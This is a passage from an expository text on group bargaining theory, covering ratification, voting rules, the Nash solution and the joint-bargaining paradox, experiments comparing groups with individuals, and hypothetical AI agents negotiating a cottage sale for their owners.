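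The ratifier has no effect if it receives none of the money, because it then gains nothing by waiting. It also doesn't help its own negotiator if it prefers what the other side would offer. In Humphreys's main result, the negotiator whose proposal the ratifier prefers gains, and the other negotiator loses.

When a deal covers several issues, needing a ratifier's approval can hurt both negotiators. Humphreys gives an example in which the two negotiators already agree on one issue but the ratifier wants something different. To win approval, one negotiator has to concede on that issue, which lowers their payoffs from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. A side therefore benefits most from a member who is tougher than the negotiator on the issues in dispute and agrees with the negotiator on everything else.

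Members may also reject an early offer so that they seem tougher than they are. Piazolo and Vanberg (2021), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, study a proposer who can make up to two proposals to two responders. Each responder alone knows what they would get if the talks broke down. Under unanimity, a responder has an incentive to signal that they need more by voting no on the first proposal. This is riskier under majority rule, because the proposer needs only one responder's vote and can turn to the other.

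Giving every member a veto can cause further delay if members can commit to rejecting low offers. In Miettinen and Vanberg's *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (2024), players dividing a fixed amount declare the smallest share they will accept, and each declaration has some chance of becoming binding. Unanimity can lead to wasteful delay in this model. Every other voting rule is efficient, even one that requires all but one of the votes, because a member who demands too much risks being left out.

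### Playing members against one another

So far, every member of a side has faced the same offer. When an offer can give members different amounts, the counterpart can try to satisfy only as many as it needs for approval. *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) examines two groups that divide a fixed surplus. Each group must approve the deal by its own voting threshold. In this setting, a group's total share rises with its threshold but does not depend on its size.

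A simplified calculation shows why a group's size may not affect the total the counterpart has to pay. Suppose the n members of a group expect to share S equally if the talks continue. The counterpart must then pay about S/n for each vote, so winning a fraction q of the votes costs about qS, which does not depend on n. In the cottage example, by contrast, adding owners raises the price of unanimous agreement because each new owner may turn out to be tougher than the rest.

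In the University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, Sethi gives the example of Canada negotiating a treaty with the United States. If the Senate needed only a simple majority, Canada could propose a deal that benefited 26 of the 50 states. Because the Senate requires two-thirds, Canada must satisfy 34, which limits its ability to play states off against one another. In Sethi and Yoo's model, a higher threshold also makes the division of the group's share among its members more equal, while a larger group makes it less equal.

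Delegation has the opposite effect and lowers the group's total share. If only a subgroup can influence proposals, the other members accept less, because they do not expect to shape the next deal and so have less to gain from rejecting a poor one. This is consistent with Schelling's example of an agent with a fixed limit, who helps because nobody can change the instructions in time. Sethi and Yoo's delegates, by contrast, are free to design a deal that suits themselves.

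Sethi and Yoo illustrate both effects with the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico. The United States gave Mexico more water from the Colorado River, used mainly by farmers in California, in return for more water from the Rio Grande that only Texas could use. Tom Connally, a senator from Texas, chaired the committee that handled important parts of the negotiation. But the treaty needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far it could favour a few states. The case fits the model, although we cannot know what Mexico would have offered under different rules.

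Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Alliances and negotiations*, also find that unanimity makes a group negotiate more aggressively than majority rule does. Bond and Eraslan point out that everyone in this model has full information and always reaches agreement, so taking a tough position never risks the deal. The model therefore shows the benefit of requiring unanimity but not the main drawback.

### Whether a team should disclose its decision rule

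Suppose three AI agents sell the cottage for Anna, Boris and Clara, whose reservation values are still 60, 80 and 100, and the buyer would pay up to 120. If all three agents must agree, they should tell the buyer so, because the buyer might otherwise offer only 80, which Clara's agent would reject. If two votes are enough, they would rather not reveal the rule, because a buyer who doesn't know it might offer 100 when 80 would be accepted.

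The buyer offers 100 if it thinks that all three agents probably have to agree. Let p be the probability it assigns to this. An offer of 100 always succeeds and earns the buyer 20. An offer of 80 succeeds only if two votes are enough, so it earns 40(1 − p) on average, which is less than 20 when p is more than one half.

Announcing a unanimity rule does not raise p, because a team that needs only two votes could announce the same thing. A buyer who initially thinks that 30 per cent of teams require unanimity still thinks so after the announcement and offers 80. Teams that do require unanimity then lose the sale. They gain from disclosing their rule only if they can prove it. Once proof is easy to provide, a team that offers none will look as if it needs only two votes.

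To prove its rule, a team has to show the buyer its code, along with evidence that the agents are running that code and that nobody can override it before the offer expires. Otherwise, the buyer can make a final offer of 95 and ask the owners to change the rule. The owners have the same role as the third party in Schelling's bet, and a buyer who can reach them may be able to negotiate the rule's removal.

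Even a fixed rule may be weaker than it looks if the members can pay one another. If the owners split a price of 85 equally, each receives about 28.3. Clara needs 33.3 for her third, so she is 5 short, but Anna needs only 20 and can give Clara the 5. With such payments, the owners can agree on any price above 80, so a buyer who expects them to do this has no reason to offer 100.

A unanimity rule is also unconvincing when the members are copies of one AI model with the same information and instructions. Such copies usually vote alike, so requiring all of them to agree makes a refusal only slightly more likely. Even agents with different private information may pool it in a shared log before they vote. They then lose the bargaining advantage the uninformed creditors had, but they also avoid the creditors' mistakes.

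Disclosing a majority rule can hurt a team when the deal allows different terms for different members, because the counterpart learns how many members it needs to win over. The team can reduce this risk by also requiring equal terms for all members. It should be more careful about disclosing members' reservation values, because a buyer who knows both the rule and the values can offer the minimum that will pass.

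If both parties fix their rules before either discloses them, they may rule out a deal that both would have accepted, as with the two crossed letters. A selling team might be barred from accepting less than 100 and a buying team from offering more than 90, even though the people they represent would have settled at 95. The teams could avoid this by exchanging their rules before making them binding, but each would then have a reason to commit first. They could also let their rules relax after a certain date, but a counterpart that knows the date can wait for it.

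## Why uniting as one bargainer can lower the members' share

A buyer who needs every owner's consent often has to offer more than a buyer who faces one owner. This suggests that owners may get less if they merge into a single bargainer. Standard bargaining theory shows when this happens and how much they lose.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gain from a deal. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible deal that maximises

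(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) … (xₙ − dₙ),

where xᵢ is what party i gets from the deal and dᵢ is party i's disagreement point. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions. The deal must leave no gain unused, it must treat identical parties alike, and it must not change when someone measures a party's gains in different units or removes options that nobody would have chosen.

Suppose Anna and Boris own the cottage equally and place no value on keeping it, and a buyer would pay up to 120. The sale needs the consent of all three. If Anna gets a and Boris gets b, the product of the three gains is a × b × (120 − a − b), which is largest when each party gains 40. The price is then 80, and each party gets a third of the total gain.

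Now suppose Anna and Boris unite and count as one party. If the price is s, the product of the two parties' gains is s × (120 − s), which is largest when s is 60. The pair gets half of the total gain, so Anna's and Boris's shares each fall from one third to one quarter, or from 40 to 30. The buyer's gain rises from 40 to 60.

This is the *joint-bargaining paradox*, which the economist John Harsanyi described in 1977. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, summarise it as the possibility that a person does worse in a coalition than alone. The loss also occurs with more than three parties. If k of n equal parties unite, each member's share falls from 1/n to 1/(k(n − k + 1)), unless all n unite. If three co-owners faced one buyer, uniting would reduce each co-owner's share from one quarter to one sixth.

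### What the pair gives up

Raising the price by 1 per cent from 60 increases each owner's gain by 1 per cent and reduces the buyer's by 1 per cent. When the owners count separately, two factors in the product of the parties' gains rise and one falls, so the price should go up. The price stays at 60 when the owners count as one party, because only one factor then rises as the buyer's falls.

Anna and Boris each have a factor because each can veto the sale. The paradox depends on the assumption that uniting replaces these two vetoes with one. It also depends on the assumption that the buyer has no use for half a cottage, since otherwise neither owner could block the deal alone.

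Economists also explain the loss by who gets to make proposals. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga attribute to Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues the idea that treating a group as one bargainer reduces several "rights to talk" to one. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) defines the right to talk as the right to make a proposal.

In a simple bargaining game, uniting can lower the members' share by giving them fewer chances to propose. The parties divide a gain of 120. In each round, they draw lots to decide who proposes a division, which takes effect only if everyone accepts it. Each refusal shrinks the total gain by 10 per cent. If Anna, Boris and the buyer are equally likely to propose, each averages 40, because the proposer keeps 48 and offers the other two 36 each, which is what they would expect after a refusal. If Anna and Boris unite, and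 the pair and the buyer each propose half the time, the pair averages 60, or 30 each if they split it equally.

In this game, a party's average share equals its share of the proposals. If Anna and Boris unite but still make two thirds of the proposals, they average 80 together, as before. Merging their vetoes therefore doesn't lower their average, provided they keep both turns.

### Applying Nash's rule within and across groups

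In *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, Chae and Heidhues (2001) extend Nash's rule to bargaining between groups. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) gives the formula, which raises each person's gain to the power of 1/c, where c is the size of that person's group, and maximises the product of the results.

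For Anna and Boris, the formula maximises √a × √b × (120 − a − b), which again gives them 30 each and the buyer 60. Members of a group have equal exponents, so they split their total according to Nash's rule. Each group's exponents add up to one, so a group of ten has the same weight as a single person.

One condition that Chae and Heidhues use to derive this solution is that, in a group of identical members, each must get what they would get as the group's sole representative if everyone else in it received the same amount. A representative of two people has to win 2 from the buyer to keep 1. But Nash's rule does not depend on the units in which parties measure their gains, so this representative has no more bargaining weight than someone negotiating alone.

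Bergantiños and colleagues prove that five other methods of dividing gains among groups lead to the same solution when nobody gains unless everyone agrees, so the result does not depend on one particular formula. The agreement among methods is weaker evidence that real groups would lose by uniting, because the solution still gives every group equal weight.

### Two cable operators in separate markets

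Uniting can benefit the members when they have separate deals. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, consider two cable operators in different areas. Each negotiates with a local broadcaster over the profit from carrying the broadcaster's channel. Neither operator could block the other's deal, so they give up no veto by uniting.

Their model uses an idea that the economist Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930. A party's *marginal risk concession* is the amount it would give up to avoid a small chance of breakdown, divided by that chance. If a deal raises the party's money from d to y, and v(y) is the value it places on having y, this amount is

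(v(y) − v(d)) / v′(y),

where v′(y) is the value of a little more money. The parties settle where their marginal risk concessions are equal. For two individuals, this gives the Nash solution. For a united pair, Chae and Heidhues add the two members' concessions together.

Suppose each market is worth 100 and everyone values money by its square root, so an extra euro matters less to someone who already has more. Bargaining separately, each operator gets 50. If the operators unite and share everything equally, the formula gives them about 63 in each market.

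The two operators can bargain harder together because a failed deal no longer leaves either with nothing. If talks fail in one market, each operator still has half the income from the other market. Chae and Heidhues call this the *fall-back position effect*. They also identify a *risk-sharing effect*, in which two operators who split the loss from a failed deal may fear it less than one who bears it alone.

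With square-root values, the whole gain comes from the fall-back position effect. If the operators' willingness to take a given gamble is the same at every level of wealth, the whole gain comes from risk sharing. If they care only about their average income, neither effect occurs and they still get 50 in each market.

A profitable union may also fail to form. Suppose one market is worth 200 and the other 100. The operators would earn 100 and 50 separately, or about 187 together. Without a binding contract, they would bargain over this money after receiving it, and would split it equally because neither could get any of it without the other's agreement. The operator from the larger market would then get about 94 instead of 100, so it would do better to stay out. A binding contract can make both better off, although Chae and Heidhues prove this only with further assumptions about the pair's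 combined attitude to risk.

They cite evidence that suppliers tend to earn less when their customers are more concentrated. This fits their theory, but large customers may have other advantages, such as lower costs.

### Gaining a veto by uniting

Two members with separate deals can also unite by agreeing that either both deals go ahead or neither does. *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately* (Konrad and Cusack, 2013) studies two buyers who each want a different item from the same seller. The seller makes take-it-or-leave-it offers without knowing what the items are worth to the buyers.

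Suppose each item's value to its buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, independently of the other item's value. The table compares separate buyers with two kinds of union. In one, each buyer can veto both purchases. In the other, the buyers tell each other their true values, pay one another where necessary and split any gain equally.

| Arrangement | Price per item | Chance of a sale | Average gain per buyer | Seller's average income |
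|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate buyers | 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 50 |
| United, with mutual veto | 33 | 44% | 14.8 | 30 |
| United, with side payments | 41 | 67% | 13.7 | 54 |

The mutual veto forces the seller to charge less, because losing one buyer means losing both. The buyers gain even though sales fail more often, but the seller loses more than the buyers gain. Side payments prevent many of these failures, so the buyers and the seller all do better than when the buyers act separately. The mutual veto has no effect if both buyers always place the same value on their items, because they would then accept or refuse together anyway.

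### Weighting a group by its members

Giving a group more weight in the Nash product is a simple way to remove the paradox. If the pair's gain gets double weight, the product becomes s² × (120 − s), and the price returns to 80. A Nash solution with unequal weights is called a *weighted Nash solution*.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proves that these are exactly the solutions that the ordinary Nash rule produces when there are several copies of each party. A pair with a weight of two therefore bargains as if its members were still two separate bargainers. The proof does not explain why the buyer should accept that weight.

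Fairness conditions do not settle the right weight either. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a whole family of solutions from such conditions. In each, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to some power α, which can be zero or any positive number. Treating the buyer as a group of one gives these results:

| α | Price | Gain per owner | Buyer's gain |
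|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 35 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 96 | 48 | 24 |

When α is zero, a group's size has no effect on its total share, as in Sethi and Yoo's model of bargaining between two groups. When α is larger, a bigger group gets a larger total share, but a party can also gain by inventing members. Anna and Boris have a good case for a weight of two because the sale needs both signatures, but bringing along a friend who owned nothing would not justify a weight of three.

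Weights can also come from the bargaining procedure. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) studies a procedure in which every member keeps an equal chance to propose, which in effect weights each group by its size. The paradox then disappears in *convex games*, where a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The cottage sale is a convex game because nobody adds anything until everyone else has agreed.

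### Coalitions that do not act as one party

Imai and Watanabe (2005), in *On the Neutrality of Coalition Formation in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, question whether people who unite must count as one party. In their model, people can sign contracts to share their winnings before they bargain over a fixed sum. They form a coalition, but everyone gets the same amount as they would without it. Imai later explained that this is because members can still bargain individually after signing. They would not choose a single representative if that reduced their total.

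Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example in which three people must agree on how to divide one unit of money. One values money in proportion to its amount, and the other two value it at the square root of its amount. The Nash solution gives the first person a half and the others a quarter each. If the other two send one of themselves as their representative, their combined share falls from a half to a third. Coalitions can gain, however, if their contracts change what the members want.

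Suppose they instead stay at the table and sign a contract that gives one of them 0.6 times the square of their combined winnings. This member's pay now rises steeply with the total, which cancels out the square root and makes them hold out for more. The pair wins two thirds. The tough member gets about 0.27 and the other 0.40, so both do better than the quarter they would get alone. (Imai suggests a multiplier of one quarter, but the tough member would then get only 0.11.)

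This is a version of Schelling's commitment tactic and has the same weaknesses. Imai also finds it unnatural that so much depends on promises about what the members would receive in situations that never arise.

### Blocking power and alternatives

Anna and Boris lose by uniting because the buyer needs both of them. Suppose instead that each owns a cottage and the buyer wants only one. If they compete, each will undercut the other until the price is close to zero. If they unite, the Nash solution gives them 60, or 30 each. This is the same amount as in the joint-bargaining paradox, but here it is much more than they would get by competing.

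The same distinction applies to unions that bargain jointly with an employer. If a factory needs every union's members to run, each union can already stop production and may lose by merging its demands with the others'. If the factory can keep running when one union strikes, a joint strike gives the unions power that none had alone.

What the members can achieve together without the counterpart also matters. In an example that Vidal-Puga takes from the economists Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, two small parties earn 1 each alone, and a larger one earns about 2.7. All three together earn about 5.2. Each party's share of that total is the average amount it adds as the parties join one at a time, with united parties joining one right after the other.

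Uniting slightly lowers each small party's share, from 1.135 to 1.125, if the pair can earn only 2 together, but raises it from 1.219 to 1.25 if they can earn 2.5. The extra 0.5 strengthens the pair's position if the larger party walks away.

*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) treats such alternatives as limits on the deal rather than as part of the disagreement point. Suppose Anna and Boris could earn 70 by renting out the cottage together. They already get 80 from the sale, so this option changes nothing. If they could earn 90, the sale would have to give them at least that much, and they would get 45 each. But if they united and the 70 became their disagreement point, the Nash solution would give them 70 plus half of the remaining 50, or 95 in total, compared with 80 as separate parties.

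The Nash solution also assumes that the parties always reach a deal. But when owners don't know the most a buyer will pay, selling separately may lose them more in missed sales than they gain from the higher asking price, as happened when the three co-owners each priced their own share.

Members who lose by uniting may leave. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga note that national parties in the European Parliament often cooperate within larger political groups without committing to the same policy on every issue. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, by Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, gives the contrasting example of a country whose local governments cannot leave it before it negotiates over greenhouse gas emissions. The paradox matters less there because the local governments have no choice about uniting.

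### Replacing several AI agents with one

Suppose three AI agents sell the cottage for Anna, Boris and Clara, who place no value on keeping it, and each agent can refuse the sale. Counting the buyer, there are four equal parties, so the Nash solution sets the price at 90 and gives each owner 30. If a single agent replaces the three and counts as one party, the price falls to 60 and each owner gets 20.

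The loss comes from merging the owners' bargaining positions, not from using fewer agents. If the three agents already negotiated as one party and the owners have identical interests, a single agent should do just as well. The owners could also let one agent speak for all of them but keep their separate rights to refuse the deal and make counter-proposals, so the buyer would still have to satisfy three parties.

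An owner who adds agents does not create real vetoes, because the owner can overrule any of them. The extra agents could still distort negotiations on a platform that gives every agent an equal chance to propose. In the game with random proposers, a sole owner with three agents facing a buyer with one would make three quarters of the proposals and take three quarters of the gain. The buyer could respond by adding agents too. The platform could prevent this by giving turns to the people whose consent the deal needs, however many agents they use.

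When agents negotiate unrelated deals for different people, replacing them with one agent may help, as it helped the cable operators. The people would have to share their income, and the agent would have to account for their dislike of risk. An agent told to maximise average profit would gain nothing from the fall-back position or risk-sharing effects. If all the deals are with the same seller, the agent could still win lower prices by committing to accept all of them or none.

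## Why members bargain differently once they share control

So far, each owner has wanted the same deal whether deciding alone or with others. But sharing control can also change what members want to offer or accept. A member may bargain harder because she expects to lose later votes, or because a discussion has changed her mind.

### A harder offer now to avoid a dispute later

Anesi and Buisseret explain the first possibility with a group of five that makes one offer in each of two periods. Suppose five cottage owners want a farmer to let them use a private road this summer and next. Each summer, they vote on a price per owner to offer the farmer. Agreeing costs the farmer either 0.2 or 0.4 per owner, with equal probability. This cost is the same in both summers, and only the farmer knows it. An owner who values access at b gains b − x if the farmer accepts a price of x, and nothing if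 the farmer refuses.

In the second summer, the farmer accepts any price that covers the cost. The owners can offer 0.4, which always succeeds, or 0.2, which succeeds only if the cost is low. Let p be the probability of the low cost c_L, and let c_H be the high cost. An owner prefers the higher offer if b − c_H is greater than p(b − c_L), which is true when b is above

b* = (c_H − p·c_L) / (1 − p).

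Here, b* is (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5, or 0.6. Owners who value access at more than 0.6 want to pay for certainty, and the others want to gamble on the low price. The table gives the average gain next summer for one owner of each kind.

| Owner's value | Side offers 0.2 | Side offers 0.4 | Side knows the cost and offers exactly that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

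Once the owners know the farmer's cost, they all want to offer exactly that amount, so they have nothing to argue about. This knowledge is worth more to an owner who would otherwise be outvoted. For the owner with a value of 0.5, learning the cost raises her gain from 0.15 to 0.20 if she decides alone, and from 0.10 to 0.20 if the others would outvote her and offer 0.4. For the owner with a value of 0.7, it adds 0.10 to the gain when deciding alone and 0.15 when the others would insist on offering 0.2.

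The owners can learn the farmer's cost by making a low offer this summer. The offer has to be more than 0.2, because a low-cost farmer who refuses it will seem to have a high cost and receive 0.4 next summer. If everyone values next summer's gains at half of this summer's, waiting is worth 0.1 to the low-cost farmer, so the owners must offer 0.3. A low-cost farmer accepts this and a high-cost farmer refuses, so either answer reveals the cost. Both would accept an offer of 0.4, so it would not reveal the cost.

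Suppose each owner's value for access changes each summer and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.45 and 0.75. An owner deciding alone prefers the offer of 0.3 if she values access this summer at less than about 0.581. Under majority rule, she has a 5 in 16 chance of being outvoted next summer, which raises this threshold to about 0.593. An owner with a value of 0.59 would therefore offer 0.4 alone but vote for 0.3 in the group.

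The effect is small in this example, since only about 4 per cent of values fall between the two thresholds. Anesi and Buisseret prove that sharing control pushes every member towards harder offers, but their proof does not establish the size of the effect.

The result depends on members not knowing who will control later votes. If the owners' values stayed the same, the same majority would be in control next summer and would have no extra reason to learn the farmer's cost this summer. Values may change if, for example, the members are delegates who could be replaced in an election.

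Information must also reduce disagreement. All five owners value access at more than 0.4, so they would all pay 0.4 if they knew the farmer needed it. If some valued access at only 0.3, they would disagree with the others about whether to pay once they learned that the farmer needed 0.4. Anesi and Buisseret show that members still prefer harder offers in this case, provided such an owner is unlikely to cast the deciding vote.

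### Why authority ends with one member

Harder offers make the talks more likely to fail, which worries the members who most want a deal. Suppose the five owners value access this summer at 0.46, 0.47, 0.582, 0.74 and 0.75. Under majority rule, the first three prefer an offer of 0.3, so the side makes that offer and the talks fail half the time. But the middle owner prefers it only because others might outvote her next summer. If she controlled the offers in both summers, she would offer 0.4 now, because an owner deciding alone does so when she values access above 0.581.

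The two keenest owners therefore do better by voting with her to give her sole control. They lose their say over next summer's offer but are certain to get access this summer. The two least keen owners can respond by proposing that the two keenest share control, since that pair would also offer 0.4. Either way, most of the owners have voted to let a smaller group decide.

Anesi and Buisseret extend this to a negotiation with no final period, in which the group can change its procedure before every offer. They prove that one member eventually holds all the authority, whatever procedure the group starts with. If two members share control, for example, one of them will eventually want an immediate deal badly enough to hand control to the other. The change is permanent because the group votes on new procedures under the existing one, so a sole decision-maker can block any return to shared control.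 Authority can also end up with a member who has a veto and always makes the first proposal.

The proof assumes that members care mainly about the present and that the counterpart's cost sometimes changes, so there is always something new to learn. It requires only a small chance in each round that the members' values form the combination needed for power to concentrate, so it does not show that power concentrates quickly. The model would not fit a union whose negotiators cannot rewrite the statutes that require regular elections.

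The economics index IDEAS lists Anesi and Buisseret's article only as a working paper. They reported the same main results in a revised version at a conference in Paris in July 2024.

### Groups and individuals in the ultimatum game

Anesi and Buisseret present their theory as a rational explanation for experiments in which groups bargain harder than individuals. Bornstein and Yaniv's *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game* (1998) reports two of these experiments, each with 80 male students. In each, 20 students played the ultimatum game one against one, and 60 played in groups of three against three.

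In the first experiment, each proposing group had up to ten minutes to agree face to face on a division, and the responding group discussed whether to accept in a similar way. Every member earned as much per point as a person playing alone. The second experiment gave the students more privacy. Proposers divided paper money and sealed their offers in envelopes, so the experimenter who carried them could not see the amounts.

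| | Individuals' average demand | Groups' average demand | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 51.4% | 60.8% | One, by a group facing a demand of 60% |
| Second experiment | 56.4% | 66.6% | One, by an individual facing a demand of 80% |

The groups asked for about ten percentage points more in both experiments. The difference in the second experiment was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, but the difference across both experiments together was significant at p < 0.01.

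Bornstein and Yaniv considered three explanations. If groups are more competitive than individuals, they should demand more as proposers and refuse more often as responders. If groups are more rational, meaning that they understand the game and care only about their own earnings, they should demand more but refuse no more often, since any offer is better than nothing. If discussion gives members a more accurate idea of what people consider fair, groups should demand the same as individuals on average, with less variation and fewer refusals.

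The third explanation fits badly, because the groups' demands were higher and more spread out than individuals' demands. Bornstein and Yaniv favoured the second, partly because groups accepted all three demands of 80 per cent they received, while the only individual who faced such a demand refused it. This is weak evidence, because if groups and individuals were equally likely to refuse, the single refusal among these four would have come from the individual one time in four.

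They also mention a fourth possibility, that the proposing groups may have expected the responders to vote by majority and so to refuse less often than one person would. Groups played only against groups, so the experiments cannot show whether the proposers behaved differently because they faced a group or because they were in one.

Fear of losing a later vote cannot explain the higher demands, because each group made a single decision and its members all earned the same amount. In the Mexico City experiment, which Anesi and Buisseret also cite, responders had no contact and showed no detectable change in how they voted. Neither experiment tests their theory. A test would need a group that bargains more than once and whose interests change.

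### Whether the toughest member leads

We can test whether the students' demands would have risen without discussion by treating each group as a team whose members don't interact. Across both experiments, 30 per cent of the individuals demanded at least 60 per cent of the money, and 5 per cent demanded at least 70 per cent. The table shows how often groups of three such people would have made these demands if they had voted by majority, or if the most demanding member had always got their way.

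| Demand | Individuals | Groups, if the majority decides | Groups, if the toughest member decides | Groups, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 30% | 22% | 66% | 70% |
| 70% or more | 5% | 1% | 14% | 45% |

If members' preferences had stayed the same, majority voting would have made high demands rarer. Letting the toughest member decide would explain how many groups demanded at least 60 per cent, but not how many demanded 70 or more. The comparison at 70 is very rough because only one of the twenty individuals demanded that much. Still, discussion seems to have given tough members more influence, made members tougher, or both.

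Robert and Carnevale found signs of both in a 1997 experiment, described in the review *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012). Groups again offered less than individuals did, and the best predictor of a group's offer was the offer of its most competitive member. Members kept making low offers when they later played alone, so the discussion had changed either what they wanted or what they thought a responder would accept. The experiment did not examine how groups respond to offers.

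Other groups follow their middle member instead. In *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak studied groups of five in a game where one party gives money and the other decides how much to return. Before any discussion, each member of the receiving group privately chose how much the group should return. A random draw determined whether one of these choices or the group's later decision would count, so members had a reason to answer honestly.

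Groups returned less than individuals did on average, a pattern known as the *selfish shift*. But Ambrus and colleagues found no sign that being in a group made people more selfish. Their groups mostly chose something close to what the median member had wanted, and the median member was less generous than the average. For example, if five people want to return 0, 1, 2, 6 and 6, their average is 3 but their median is 2. If the group follows its median member, it will look more selfish than its members are on average, even if nobody changes their mind.

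This explanation does not fit Bornstein and Yaniv's experiments. The median student bargaining individually demanded exactly half the money, which was less than the average, so groups that followed the median would have demanded less than individuals did on average, but the groups demanded more.

The two patterns may come from differences between the tasks. A group deciding how much to return has already received the money and faces no risk of refusal, while a proposing group has to guess what the other side will accept. A confident member who says the responders will accept 30 per cent may be hard to contradict.

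### The discontinuity effect

Psychologists call groups' tendency to compete more than individuals do the *discontinuity effect*. Most of the evidence comes from the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two parties each choose whether to cooperate or compete. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both compete. If only one competes, that party gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both compete.

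Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in situations of this general kind. Groups were usually more competitive. The difference was larger under four conditions:

- The opponent could choose freely, or the experimenter made it always cooperate, instead of making it copy the participants' behaviour.
- The members made one decision as a group instead of deciding separately.
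- The two sides could communicate freely.
- The parties' interests conflicted strongly.

Communication widens the gap in cooperation between individuals and groups. According to Kugler and colleagues, talking to the opponent makes individuals much more cooperative, but it helps groups less because they do not trust what other groups tell them.

Wildschut and colleagues attribute the discontinuity effect to fear and greed. A group may compete because it expects the other group to take advantage of it, or because its members encourage one another to take advantage of the other group. Greed could explain why the difference between groups and individuals is large against an opponent that always cooperates, since nobody has reason to fear such an opponent. Exploiting an opponent that copies the participants' moves soon stops being profitable.

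Group members may also compete more because outsiders cannot tell who voted to compete. In *The Role of Identifiability in the Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1995) told some members that the other group would learn how they had voted, and these members made fewer competitive choices. By the same reasoning, a negotiating side may vote for a tougher position if it publishes only the result than if it publishes each member's vote.

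In an experiment by Morgan and Tindale that Kugler and colleagues describe, a single member who wanted to compete got the whole group to compete in more than half the cases. In a group of three, this could not happen if members kept their original preferences and decided by majority vote, because the other two would outvote that member.

Groups might also compete more because they are facing another group. Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, tested this separately from the effect of being in a group. Being in a group and facing one both made people more competitive, but the evidence was stronger for being in a group. Kugler and colleagues report mixed results on the opponent's role. One study found the most competition between two groups, less between a group and an individual, and the least between two individuals. Two others found that it made no difference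 whether the opponent was a group.

The discontinuity effect also occurs outside the prisoner's dilemma. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* lists studies that found it in Japan, outside the laboratory, and in a negotiation over several issues where one side's gains were the other's losses.

But groups are not always more aggressive. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, players could attack an opponent before it attacked them. About 40 per cent of individuals attacked other individuals, and groups of three attacked other groups at almost the same rate. Groups attacked more often only when they faced a single person. The same article describes a study by Wolf and colleagues that found the discontinuity effect in the prisoner's dilemma but not in three games with more than one stable outcome. In one of these,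 chicken, both parties do worst when neither gives way, so a party that fears its opponent will stand firm has a reason to yield. A working paper that Kugler and colleagues cite did find the effect in chicken, but it was weaker than in the prisoner's dilemma.

The voting rule can also make groups more or less aggressive. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) study conflicts in which a party can bluff, as in poker, gaining if the opponent backs down but risking a loss if the opponent does not. In their model, members of a group have the same average payoffs but assess each option slightly differently, and they vote on what to do. Depending on the payoffs, groups can bluff more or less than standard game theory predicts. The results of an experiment that varied the payoffs, group sizes and voting rules broadly fitted the theory.

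### Selfish, rational or competitive

In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish group, a frightened group and a group that understands the game well should all compete, so researchers have used other games to separate these explanations.

In the *dictator game*, one party divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The dividing party has nothing to fear from the other, so if groups give less than individuals, they must care less about the other party. Studies disagree on whether groups give less. According to Kugler and colleagues, Cason and Mui found in 1997 that groups tended to give more than individuals, while Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found in 2009 that groups gave significantly less.

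Luhan and colleagues suggested that the design of Cason and Mui's earlier experiment might explain the difference. Cason and Mui used pairs, who talked face to face and then went to the front of a room to receive their results and payment, so others could easily see who they were. The later experiment used groups of three who talked by computer. Members of such groups may support one another's selfishness more easily and feel less embarrassed by it. But the two experiments differed in several ways, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered.

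In auctions, competitiveness and rationality lead to different bids. When an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much, the winner is often the one who overestimated its value most and therefore paid too much. Rational bidders allow for this *winner's curse* by bidding less. In one experiment that Kugler and colleagues cite, groups suffered more from the winner's curse than individuals, but only after gaining experience and when all members had the same information. In another experiment, about company takeovers, groups made better bids than individuals and suffered less from the curse.

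Kugler and colleagues conclude from the literature as a whole that groups usually come closer than individuals to the rational and selfish player of game theory. They make exceptions for highly competitive settings such as auctions, and for some games where generosity can create large gains for everyone. One reason for the general pattern is that groups do well at tasks whose correct answer members recognise once someone says it. If one student in the ultimatum game points out that the responders lose money by refusing, the other two can see that this is true. They may still disagree about whether the responders will care, because nobody can prove that in the same way.

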